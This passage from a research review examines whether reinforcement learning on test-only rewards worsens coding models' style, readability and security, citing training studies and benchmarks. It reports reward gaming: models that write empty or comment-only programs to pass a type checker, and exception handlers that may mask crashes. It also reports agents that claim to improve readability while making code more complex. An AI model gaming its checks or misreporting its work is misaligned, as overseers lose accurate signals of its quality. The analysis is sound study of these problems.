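Borg and colleagues also reported the weak link between perplexity and CodeHealth mentioned earlier. Qwen's median perplexity was 1.73 on healthy programs and 1.77 on unhealthy ones. Gemma's was slightly higher on healthy programs, at 2.09 compared with 2.02. The differences were tiny for all five open models, and healthy programs did not consistently have lower perplexity, even though all five models could change them more safely.

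### How much models depend on names

CodeHealth mostly measures structure, so renaming a variable rarely changes it. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) studied names directly by giving seven models tasks from an earlier experiment, in which 50 computer science students predicted the output of short Python and JavaScript functions. Each function came in several versions that computed the same thing, including one with meaningless names, one with misleading names, and one with *flattened* control flow, in which a loop jumps between numbered steps instead of following the usual order of statements. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for the two strongest models and for the students.

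| | Original | Meaningless names | Misleading names | Flattened | Flattened with meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 | 56.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 | 37.6 | 33.0 |
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 | 34.2 | 31.1 |
| Most experienced students | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 40.0 | 37.5 |

Meaningless names barely changed the two models' scores, while misleading names lowered them by 11 to 12 points. The most experienced students did better with misleading names than with the original ones. Le and colleagues attribute this to the students relying on structure instead of names. No model showed the same gain. The group of experienced students was small, so their result could be partly chance. The models were also small, and the functions had fewer than 15 lines, so it was possible to trace each one without knowing what its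 variables meant.

Names matter more when a model has to explain what code is for than when it has to predict what the code will do. *When Names Disappear* (2025) replaced the names in otherwise identical code. According to figures cited by Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, GPT-4o's accuracy at summarizing classes fell from 87.3% to 58.7%, while its accuracy at predicting what code would do when run fell less. This makes sense because names convey a program's purpose, which a model can't always recover from the operations alone. Debugging often requires a model to work out both what the code does and what it was meant to do.

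A bad name can also persist through repeated edits. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 kept plausible but wrong names when it reconstructed obfuscated code. The paper also cites earlier experiments on smaller code models in which misleading names did more harm than random strings. An agent that names a pre-tax value `total_price` could therefore mislead itself throughout an episode.

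These results suggest that training on debugging discourages misleading names more than uninformative ones. A name like `x2` may barely hinder debugging in a short function, especially if the model still has its earlier reasoning in context. In a large project, the model also needs names to find the right code, and experiments on short functions don't measure this.

### Whether clean projects help agents succeed

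Trivedi and Schmitt built six pairs of whole projects in Java and Python. The two projects in each pair behaved the same but differed in cleanliness, measured mainly by the number of rule violations SonarQube found. For three pairs, AI agents made a clean project messier by duplicating logic, merging small functions into larger ones and adding dead code. For the other three, agents cleaned up a messy project. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, for 660 trials. The task descriptions named no files or functions, so the agent had to find the relevant code itself.

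On average, the agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the clean versions and 92.1% on the messy ones. On the clean versions, it read 7.1% fewer tokens, wrote 8.5% fewer, and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. It read fewer tokens on the clean version in 16 of the 27 tasks designed to involve messy code, and more in the other 11. On the clean versions, it read 10.7% fewer tokens for tasks that spanned several modules, but 1.8% more for tasks centred on one complicated function or class.

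Two tasks help explain the difference. In one, the messy version handled hundreds of instructions in two enormous functions, while the clean version used named helpers. The agent could search for the helper it needed, and read 35% fewer tokens than with the messy version. In the other, the clean-up had moved surrounding code into separate functions without simplifying the part that mattered, and the agent read 8% more. Splitting up code helps an agent when the relevant part becomes easier to find, but not when the split only adds more places to look.

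Both researchers work at SonarSource, which makes SonarQube and would have benefited from finding that clean code improves success. This makes their finding of no effect on success more credible, but it is a reason for caution about the savings they report. Pass rates were above 90%, however, so clean code had little room to help. The study shows that a strong agent can get through messy code with modest extra work. Rewarding such an agent only for passing tests would therefore not favor clean code, though a penalty on steps or tokens might.

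### What happens when agents extend their own code

An agent might still learn the value of readable code if it has to keep building on code it wrote earlier. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in this situation with 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files, then has to add other languages, search by code structure, and automatic fixes. The agent starts each later stage with its code from the previous one but without the earlier conversation. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal design, and it never sees the tests.

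The team measured *verbosity*, the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. They also measured *erosion*, the share of a program's complexity in functions with more than ten independent paths. Across 15 models, verbosity rose in 75.5% of the sequences and erosion in 77%. The average number of highly complex functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages, partly because the model repeated nearly identical branches for seven command-line options instead of writing a helper function.

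The earlier comparison of verbosity in agents' code and human projects comes from this benchmark. The agents' code was also twice as eroded (0.68 against 0.34). Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects too, so this isn't unique to models. Comparing how quickly the code got worse is less fair, because agents were building new programs and adding a major feature at every stage, while most commits to an established project change only a small part of it.

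The share of stages in which the agents passed all the tests of core features also fell, from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the cost per stage more than doubled. No agent solved a whole problem, and GPT-5.5, which did best overall, passed every test, including those from earlier stages, on only 14.8% of stages.

If messy code caused these failures, cleaner code should have reduced them. Orlanski and colleagues tried prompts that told three GPT models to avoid verbose and over-engineered code. For GPT-5.5, erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages on which it passed every test fell too, from 14.8% to 9.2%. For GPT-5.3 Codex, erosion fell from 0.64 to 0.42 and success stayed at 11.2%. GPT-5.4 passed slightly fewer stages when earlier tests counted and slightly more when they didn't. Each change in success amounts to only a handful of stages, and the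 instructions may have distracted the models from getting the program right. Still, cleaner code produced no clear gain in success, even though it had a much better chance to help on this benchmark than in an ordinary training episode.

Another explanation is that the agents' earlier code didn't work. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of real Python projects and had agents attempt each later change twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own. The tasks and tests were the same in both runs, and every change began in a fresh session. The study covered five coding systems with two models each.

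Over 1,996 pairs of runs, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers' code. But in 68% of the pairs, the agent's code already failed tests from an earlier task. In the other 647 pairs, where it passed all the earlier tests, agents solved the new task only 1.4 points less often from their own code, with a confidence interval from 4.0 points worse to 1.1 points better. When success also required the earlier tests to keep passing, agents did 2.3 points better from their own code. So most of the harm came from broken code, and an agent's working code was about as good a starting point as the developers' code.

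This is the strongest evidence against a large incentive for readability, because it compares the same task with two different histories. It doesn't rule out a small effect or one that takes longer to appear. The median change by the developers was 17 lines in a single file, and an agent had to build on at most two of its own earlier changes. In an exploratory analysis, though, when an agent's earlier change was less complex than the developers' version, the agent was more likely to solve a later task that it had failed when starting from the developers' code. This was one of 24 associations the team estimated, so it needs replication.

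### Code that is readable to a model but not to people

Even if debugging rewards readable code, the code only has to be readable to the model itself during training. Some of what helps a model also helps people, such as an accurate name or a helper function that is easy to find. But a model might also learn to leave itself long notes in comments, as Cursor's Composer 2 did during training, or to repeat information in several files so that it doesn't have to look it up. People would find this code cluttered, but the clutter wouldn't affect the test results.

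Le and colleagues found that their four reasoning models tended to fail on the same functions as the students, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.47, while the other three models showed almost no such pattern. If reasoning models struggle with some of the same things as people, code that is easier for them to debug should be somewhat easier for people too. But correlations of this size still allow for large differences, and misleading names affected the models quite differently from the most experienced students.

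Agents' attempts to improve readability also give mixed results. *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?* (Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) examined 403 commits in which AI agents said they were making Python code clearer or more readable. The Maintainability Index fell in 56.1% of them, though the median fall was tiny. The number of independent paths through the code rose in 42.7% and fell in only 9.7%. Some commits also contained other changes, and neither metric measures whether names or explanations improved. The results show that an agent's claim to have made code more readable isn't good evidence that the code is simpler.

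The usual training episode also ends too early to reward maintainability, because nobody has to add a feature to the agent's code after its patch passes. Developers could extend the episode with several follow-up tasks in fresh sessions and credit the agent's earlier design decisions for later successes. The reward would still depend only on tests, but those tests would measure whether the code was easy to change. The small effects that Pan and colleagues found suggest that two follow-up tasks would be too few.

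Training could also use a weaker model as the reader. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), researchers at OpenAI trained a strong model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model could check. People also became better at checking those solutions, whereas training only for correct answers had made solutions harder to follow. The method may not transfer directly to code, because code that is easy to check isn't always easy to change. But a similar method could have a weaker model carry out each follow-up task and reward the stronger model when the tests then pass. In the experiment by Borg and colleagues, smaller models benefited most from healthy code, so using them for the follow-up tasks would strengthen the reward for writing it.

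## How far a short reinforcement run can move a pretrained model

Even when a test-only reward favours worse code, training might end before the model's style changes much. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens of text and code, while reinforcement learning may update the model only a few hundred or a few thousand times. The argument is that habits learned in pretraining should survive so few updates.

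This argument conflates four quantities that can differ greatly: the number of updates, the computing power, the information the model receives, and the change in its behaviour. DeepSWE's training was tiny by the first three measures, yet 200 updates raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 23% to 42%.

### Updates and compute

Together AI trained DeepSWE on 64 GPUs for six days, with eight attempts at each of 64 tasks per update. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a much longer run, in which they trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 updates with a recipe they call ScaleRL. They also report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts the post-training budget at more than 10% of the pretraining cost. Cursor's *Introducing Composer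 1.5* (2026) states that post-training this coding model took more compute than pretraining its base model.

| Model | Date | Updates | Compute after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 10,400 | 3.75% of pretraining, for reinforcement learning alone |
| DeepSWE | July 2025 | 200 | About 9,200 GPU-hours |
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | October 2025 | 7,400 | 100,000 GPU-hours |
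| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | "Thousands" | Over 10% of pretraining, for all post-training |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | Not stated | Over 100% of pretraining, for all post-training |

Reinforcement learning took a small share of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's compute in early 2025, but that is no longer true of every coding model. Cursor built Composer 1.5 by scaling up reinforcement learning 20 times on the same pretrained model as its predecessor. Cursor gives no absolute figures, and post-training can include other methods, but reinforcement learning probably accounts for most of the increase in post-training compute. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor says that 85% of the compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning, but it doesn't separate the two. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from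 o1 to o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok-3 to Grok-4. Neither comparison shows how much compute went to reinforcement learning relative to pretraining.

Research on dividing a training budget doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning's share will keep rising. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on records of human chess games, then used reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards on chess puzzles. For their 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning grew from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that the best share rises with the budget at first and then falls, and that pretraining should always get the largest share. Both settings are far simpler than training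 a commercial coding model.

Compute is a poor measure of how much a model learns. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes into generating answers, and a group of eight long attempts that all fail uses a lot of it without changing the model.

### How much information the rewards carry

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information about each program. If a model's programs pass with probability $p$, the average is

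$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which is 1 when half of them pass, about 0.47 when one in ten does and about 0.08 when one in a hundred does. DeepSWE's 200 updates used 512 attempts each, so all its rewards together carried at most 102,400 bits, or 12.8 kilobytes. The useful amount was smaller, because groups in which every attempt got the same reward had no effect. At ScaleRL's standard batch of 768 answers, 7,400 updates come to at most 5.7 million bits. Partial credit raises the limit only a little, since a score from 0 to 10 carries at most about 3.5 bits.

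Pretraining provides far more information. Qwen's median perplexity of 1.73 on healthy Python programs, mentioned earlier, corresponds to about 0.8 bits per token. At that rate, ten trillion tokens carry about eight trillion bits, roughly 80 million times as much as DeepSWE's rewards. A model doesn't retain most of this, but even one bit in a thousand would be roughly 80,000 times as much as the rewards.

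The rewards from a short run therefore couldn't teach a model an unfamiliar programming language and its libraries. But specifying whether a model should write clean or tangled code takes only one bit, and specifying a hundred such choices takes a hundred bits. Because rewards are noisy, finding out which choice passes more often takes many attempts, but 102,400 are plenty. At the earlier pass rates of 60% for tangled programs and 50% for clean ones, the difference would be about 32 times its standard error by the end of the run, assuming the attempts are independent. A difference of one percentage point would still be about three times its standard error.

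This calculation shows that a short run can change a model's habits, but not which way they will change.

### Why default habits change faster than rare skills

A habit such as wrapping code in exception handlers can appear in almost any program, so nearly every update can strengthen or weaken it. Suppose that an update multiplies the probability of passing programs by 1.1 and that of failing programs by 0.9, and that the model can change only how often it uses each style. If tangled programs pass 60% of the time and other programs pass 50% of the time, each update raises the odds of tangled code by 2%. The table shows how these increases compound when half of the programs are tangled at the start.

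| Advantage of tangled code in pass rate | After 200 updates | After 2,000 updates | After 7,400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 98% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 point | 60% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1 points | 51% | 60% | 81% |

The size of each update is invented, and larger updates would shift the style sooner, but the pattern would be the same. A short run protects a habit only if dropping it gains little, and making the run ten times as long changes the model's style about as much as making the advantage ten times as large. If the habits that help tests pass are worth about a percentage point each, 200 updates would leave most of the original style in place, but the several thousand updates in DeepSeek's or Khatri's runs would not.

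Short runs protect better against random drift. If tangled and clean programs passed equally often in this example, chance would typically shift the share of tangled code by about 3 points over 200 updates and 18 points over 7,400. Chance shifts partly cancel out across updates, unlike those from a steady advantage, which keep adding up.

The starting frequency matters too. If one program in a thousand is tangled at the start, 200 updates that each raise the odds of tangled code by 2% bring the share to only about 5%. A short run is therefore most likely to change habits that the starting model already shows fairly often.

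A short run provides much less evidence about skills that apply to only one kind of problem. Suppose one kind of bug appears in 1% of training tasks, and the model fixes it once in every thousand attempts. In a run the size of DeepSWE's, the model would meet this bug in 128 groups, make 1,024 attempts and succeed about once. That one success might make the same fix slightly more likely, but the model would need far more practice to use it reliably.

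In chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, reinforcement learning on easy puzzles mostly made the model more likely to play correct moves it already preferred. On hard puzzles, it could bring out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced some wrong moves. These runs lasted 1,000 to 5,000 updates, so a behaviour that is rare at the start may not stay rare in a longer run. For the larger models, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts hardly rose, which suggests that most of the improvement came from using existing abilities more reliably.

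The chess models' success rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of reinforcement compute, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same amount. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the same pattern for language models and attributes it to training selecting among strategies, though its predictions were less reliable for code than for mathematics. If every update uses the same compute, updates 21 to 200 add as much as updates 201 to 2,000. Stopping early therefore avoids less of the change than the number of updates suggests. This pattern describes success on the training task, and style might follow a different curve.

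Shen and colleagues also found that models with more pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning. The same was true of a 1-billion-parameter language model that they pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. These results count against the simple idea that more pretraining makes a model harder to change, though it might still make the model's style harder to change.

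### Whether reinforcement learning changes only a few weights

Some evidence from models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, seems to support the argument that short runs change little. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of published models before and after reinforcement learning, and found that only 5% to 30% had changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 14% had changed, despite its long run. Supervised fine-tuning changed 85% to 94%.

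Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models were nearly identical to those from the first runs and performed as well or better. One might conclude that reinforcement learning adjusts a small part of the model and leaves the rest, including most of its coding style, alone.

But much of this pattern comes from rounding. All the models in the comparison used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding removes any change smaller than about 0.00006. Reinforcement learning often uses a learning rate of around 0.000001, and a typical update then moves a weight by about the same amount. A weight near 0.02 therefore has to move in the same direction for about 60 updates before its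 rounded value changes.

When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in float32, a more precise 32-bit format, the trained models performed identically, but no weights stayed unchanged. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain how both results can be right. In five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, training computed a change to about 99% of the weights at every update, but about 99% of the rounded values stayed the same. Many systems keep a float32 copy of the weights during training, where small changes add up until they are large enough to survive rounding.

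Reinforcement learning seems to move weights less than supervised fine-tuning does, and rounding doesn't explain the whole difference. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a measure designed for bfloat16 and found that supervised fine-tuning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model left 2.8% of the weights unchanged. Other developers then trained two models from the result by reinforcement learning, which left 53.8% and 36.3% of the weights unchanged. Smaller learning rates probably account for part of the difference, because reinforcement learning tends to become unstable at larger ones.

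Changing a small share of a model's weights can still change its behaviour a lot. Even if only 14% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 671 billion weights changed, that is about 94 billion weights, and its accuracy on competition mathematics rose about fivefold. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changes were spread across almost every layer. A habit that affects every program the model writes could depend on relatively few weights, so we can't tell from the share of unchanged weights whether the habit survived.

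### How quickly behaviour changes in training

However, rounding can delay changes in behaviour. Many training systems update the float32 weights but use a rounded copy to write the answers. Gao and Gao (2026) found in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* that this copy could lag 50 to 150 updates behind. In a run of 200 updates, that lag could hide much of the change. If the learning rate falls towards zero, the rounded copy may never catch up.

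They measured the effect on logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. After a single update, a small Qwen model running in float32 went from solving 17% of 64 puzzles to 84%. The rounded copy was still at 19% after three updates. One update is very unlikely to have taught the model to reason about such puzzles, so it probably changed how the model used an ability it already had, for example by getting it to finish its reasoning or give its answer in the expected form. If so, one update was enough to change a default habit.

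Gao and Gao propose a different rounding rule that, on average, keeps the copy writing the answers up to date with training. The rule improved accuracy in most of their comparisons, although they tested only fairly small models and ran many configurations just once. Developers who adopt it, or who train in float32, would also lose an accidental limit on changes in style.

A model's traits can shift quickly even when the shift lowers the reward. On another kind of logic puzzle, the model with ordinary rounding learned normally for about twenty updates. Between updates 30 and 60, its answers grew until many hit the 2,048-token limit, while its training reward fell. Accuracy dropped from a peak of 57% to 33% by the end. The reward didn't favour long answers, so the longer answers look like a side effect of the training procedure. With the new rounding rule, three of four runs avoided the collapse,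 but the fourth lost much of its accuracy in its last fifteen updates.

DeepSWE's behavior also changed during its short run. Together AI reports that the model learned to look for a project's existing tests and to think through unusual inputs before submitting a patch. It also came to use about 2,000 tokens of reasoning to find a bug but only 100 to 200 for routine steps such as searching for a term. The reward didn't measure any of these habits directly, but they are the kind that would help patches pass. These descriptions come from selected examples, so they don't show how common each habit was before and after training.

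In another figure from the same project, the agent's responses got shorter on average during training, while the number of steps per task rose. Together AI attributes this partly to excluding unfinished attempts from the updates. A rule about which attempts to learn from can therefore change a model's style even when the reward depends only on test results.

Other traits have proved more stable. In the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, most of the improvement on school mathematics came within about 500 updates, but the three models kept very different answer lengths. The smallest, which its developers had already trained to reason at length, wrote about 450 to 500 tokens per answer, while the other two stayed near 150 to 180, so the reward evidently didn't push all three towards one style. Together AI also saw little change in some of its runs. When the team started from models tuned on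 output from Claude Sonnet 3.7 or 4, performance had not improved after 100 updates, and training on two other task collections gave only limited gains.

Researchers measured accuracy, answer length and working habits in these runs, but not the readability of code. Accuracy and length can change within tens of updates, but DeepSeek's smaller model began mixing languages only gradually. Code style could follow either pattern, depending on how much a habit affects test results and how common it is at the start. Developers could find out with little extra work by saving a copy of the model every 20 updates, having each copy write programs for the same prompts, and counting traits such as blanket exception handlers, duplicated code and very long functions. If these counts changed mainly in the first 100 updates, even keeping a run as short as DeepSWE's would do little to protect code style.

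## Code quality measured in training runs

In a training run, all of these forces act at once, along with any advantage that worse code has on the tests. The direct way to measure their combined effect is to train a model on tests alone and compare its code before and after. Few researchers have done this, because most studies of training for code quality aim to show that an added reward works. Kadam found that only 15 of 124 training studies measured any quality they didn't target. But two experiments trained comparison models without the quality reward, and one also published scores for the starting models.

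### What a valid comparison needs

Every run should start from the same model and use the same problems and the same number of updates and attempts. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) describes such a comparison. A model trained using GRPO with a reward for correctness alone solved 39.6% of its test issues, and its checks on its own work had a precision of 28.5%. Adding a reward for good checks raised these figures to 40.7% and 38.4%. Because everything else matched, the difference in precision very probably came from the added reward. But this doesn't show that training on correctness alone had made the model's checks less precise.

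Researchers need a quality score from before training to tell whether training on tests alone lowers code quality. Suppose a model's code scores 0.7 for quality after training on tests alone and 0.8 after training with a quality reward. The gap between these scores is the same whether the starting model scored 0.7 or 0.8. If it scored 0.7, test-only training did not change quality. If it scored 0.8, test-only training lowered quality, and the quality reward only prevented that loss.

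Programs that pass the tests also need to be scored separately, because otherwise a change in the pass rate can look like a change in style. *RLPF* (2026) does this for speed. Among correct programs, 36.6% failed to run faster than a baseline when the reward covered only correctness, compared with 15.0% when it also covered performance. Comparing only passing programs can still mislead, because a trained model solves harder problems, and correct programs for hard problems tend to have more maintainability issues, as o3's did. The fairest comparison would use only problems that the model solves both before and after training.

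### Three small models with and without a quality reward

Robeyns and Aitchison trained three open models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on 200 Python problems, using GRPO with β = 0.001. They trained each model once with rewards for correctness, quality and formatting, and once without the quality reward as a control. The formatting reward only required a single well-formed block of code, so the control reward was close to a test-only reward. The table gives scores on problems the models had not trained on, with correctness measured as the share of tests passed.

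| Model | Quality, control | Quality, with quality reward | Correctness, control | Correctness, with quality reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

All three models wrote better code by this measure when the reward included quality. Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that quality improved without any loss of correctness, but OLMo's correctness was 29% lower than its control's. The reward's weights help explain this drop, since quality made up half of the reward and correctness three tenths. OLMo's 0.073 gain in quality added about 0.037 to its reward, while its 0.088 loss in correctness subtracted only 0.026.

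These results show that training can raise the quality score and that the control models had not reached the best possible score. Whether the control models' code got worse during training is unclear, because the table has no scores for the untrained models. The caption to a plot of Qwen's training describes a 10% improvement in quality for the model with the quality reward. If that is an improvement over the starting model, Qwen began at about 0.78 to 0.80, and the control, which finished at 0.766, declined only slightly. If it is an improvement over the control, Qwen's starting score remains unknown.

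The choice of problems also makes a decline harder to detect. Each problem came with a flawed program for the model to improve. One program kept an unnecessary log file and put category names through a cryptographic hash before comparing them. A control model could score badly just by leaving these flaws in place, even if it had learned no bad habits during training.

To check that the quality score reflected real improvements, Robeyns and Aitchison had human experts compare pairs of Qwen's programs without knowing which model wrote each one. The experts preferred the program from the model with the quality reward in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%). This is good evidence that people could see the difference, but some of the preference may have been for code that worked, because the preferred model was correct more often and Robeyns and Aitchison don't report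 limiting the pairs to working programs.

The published examples are mixed. In one, the control model's program sets a variable that it never uses, and the program from the model with the quality reward omits that variable. But in another, the quality-reward model's program computes a hash of its input and never uses the hash. In a third, that model's program silently skips any input that isn't a whole number, which could hide an error.

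### Type checks before and after training

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, scored their models both before and after training. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and trained each one on tests alone, on quality alone, and on both. They used PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.001. PPO is an older algorithm than GRPO and estimates advantages using a second model.

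They measured maintainability with MyPy, a tool that checks Python code for missing or inconsistent type annotations. The quality reward was 1 if MyPy found no problems and 0 otherwise. The table gives percentages for 519 algorithmic problems held out from training. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Training | Passed tests | Passed MyPy | Passed MyPy, among programs that passed tests |
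|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | None | 19.7 | 21.8 | 25.5 |
| 0.5B | Tests only | 25.0 | 17.3 | 30.0 |
| 0.5B | Tests and quality | 30.6 | 95.6 | 95.0 |
| 3B | None | 49.9 | 14.1 | 19.7 |
| 3B | Tests only | 56.1 | 14.6 | 20.3 |
| 3B | Tests and quality | 55.5 | 92.7 | 94.4 |
| 7B | None | 59.0 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| 7B | Tests only | 66.7 | 15.0 | 18.2 |
| 7B | Tests and quality | 66.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 |

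Test-only training hardly changed the two larger models' MyPy results. For the 7B model, the number of programs without problems fell from 82 to 78 out of 519, which could easily be chance.

The smallest model's results show why passing programs need separate scores. Its share of programs without MyPy problems fell by 4.4 percentage points overall but rose among those that passed. By the earlier formula for changes in quality, the higher pass rate added 0.3 points, the change among passing programs added 1.1, and the change among failing programs subtracted 5.8. Training probably moved some of the easier problems from the failing group to the passing group. If so, the remaining failures were on harder problems, and their lower scores don't necessarily reflect worse style.

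The 7B model's score for type annotations began at 15.8% and ended at 92.3% with the quality reward and 15.0% without it. Nearly all of the gap between the final scores therefore came from improvement under the quality reward. Without the starting score, the gap could be misread as damage from test-only training. The smaller gaps that Robeyns and Aitchison found could also come almost entirely from improvement under a quality reward.

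In the same experiment, the 7B model trained on both rewards wrote far more programs without type problems than the one trained on tests alone, yet both passed the tests on 66.7% of problems. The 3B models also had similar pass rates, while the 0.5B model's pass rate was 5.6 points higher with the quality reward. For the larger models, the test reward did little to favor better or worse type annotations, so the stable scores in the test-only runs don't show that anything was preventing code quality from changing.

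MyPy also covers only a small part of code quality. It doesn't check names, duplication or nesting. Each program either passed or failed, so one missing annotation counted the same as a dozen faults. About 85% of the larger models' programs already failed at the start, so this measure could not have shown those programs getting worse. The programming problems came from APPS, a collection that Robeyns and Aitchison rejected as too simple to reveal differences in quality.

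The reward may also have encouraged programs to hide errors with exception handlers, which MyPy doesn't detect. Yao and colleagues gave a program −1 if it crashed and 0 if it ran but failed every test. They describe this penalty as part of the combined reward, but it probably applied in the test-only runs too, because they say they otherwise left the training procedure unchanged. If it did, an exception handler that returned a wrong answer instead of crashing would have raised the reward from −1 to 0.

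### How secure database queries disappeared

Yao and colleagues ran the same comparison on security, another trait that ordinary tests don't reward, and found that test-only training made code much less secure.

The models wrote Python programs that looked up records in a database. If such a program pastes a user's input straight into the query, an attacker can type database commands instead of, say, a price. The usual protection is a *parameterized* query, which has placeholders for the values, and the program sends the values separately. Yao and colleagues trained the models on 339 of these tasks and tested them on another 85. The table gives the percentage of programs in which their detector found no such weakness.

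| Model | Before training | After training on ordinary tests | After training on ordinary and safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 54.1 | 4.7 | 82.4 |
| 3B | 45.9 | 8.2 | 88.2 |
| 7B | 88.2 | 5.9 | 89.4 |

Before training, 50 of the 7B model's 55 programs that passed the tests were also secure. After training on ordinary tests, only 3 of 74 were, so the change can't be due to a different mix of passing and failing programs.

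The KL penalty was far too small to prevent this. If the 7B model's rate of writing secure code fell from 88.2% to 5.9% on every prompt, the divergence would increase by about 1.8 nats. At a coefficient of 0.001, that would lower the reward by 0.0018.

Three models that started with very different habits all ended up writing insecure code more than 90% of the time, which is unlikely to be chance. If training had only strengthened each model's most common style, the 7B model would have become more secure. Something in the training evidently favoured insecure queries, but it isn't clear what.

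The starting models' pass rates don't show whether insecure code was more likely to pass. According to rates calculated from the published figures, insecure programs passed more often than secure ones for the 0.5B model (46% versus 37%), about equally often for the 3B model (61% versus 59%), and less often for the 7B model (50% versus 67%). The 7B comparison includes only ten insecure programs, and all three comparisons combine different tasks, so insecure code could still have had an advantage among programs written for the same prompt.

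The penalty for crashing may have contributed. A parameterized query crashes if the number of placeholders doesn't match the number of values, which can't happen when the program pastes the values into the query text. Any advantage from pasting was tiny by the end of training. At each model size, the model trained on both tests and security solved one fewer of the 85 tasks than the model trained on ordinary tests, and at least 89% of its programs were secure. Developers could therefore have kept nearly all of the gain in correctness without losing security.

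The last column of the table is encouraging for training with tests alone. In those runs, Yao and colleagues replaced the detector in the reward with safety tests for each task, so the reward depended entirely on tests. The 7B model stayed about as secure as at the start, and it passed the ordinary tests on 84.7% of tasks, compared with 87.1% without the safety tests. This fits the earlier argument that tests for a fault can offset other tests that happen to reward it.

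Results were less extreme on a second set of tasks, which covered many kinds of security weakness. After training on ordinary tests, the share of secure programs fell from 36.0% to 14.0% for the 0.5B model, from 33.5% to 28.0% for the 3B model and from 39.0% to 34.8% for the 7B model. Among the 7B model's passing programs, the secure share stayed at 36.7%. Training with safety tests also helped less on these tasks, leaving only 34% to 47% of programs secure.

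The detector may have flagged some secure programs. Yao and colleagues designed it to miss as few weaknesses as possible, which tends to produce false alarms, and it uses rules of thumb to recognize protected inputs. But false alarms would have to be much more common after training than before to explain a fall from 88% to 6%.

Yao and colleagues also tracked the 0.5B model during training on both rewards, and its security score levelled off before its correctness score. In their example, the model first pasted inputs into the query and treated an "or" in the instructions as "and". Later it used placeholders but still had the logic wrong, and it got both right only at the end. This fits the earlier argument that a short run can change a default habit more easily than teach a skill.

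### When a better score doesn't mean better code

A model can also pass an analyser's checks without writing useful code. In early experiments with a reward for quality alone, Yao and colleagues found that a model learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments. On the algorithmic problems, the 0.5B model trained this way passed MyPy 99.8% of the time, but the share of problems it solved fell from 19.7% to 4.4%. The 7B model passed MyPy 94.4% of the time and still solved 56.5% of the problems, slightly fewer than before training. The smallest model's share may have fallen so far because it wrote so few working programs to begin with.

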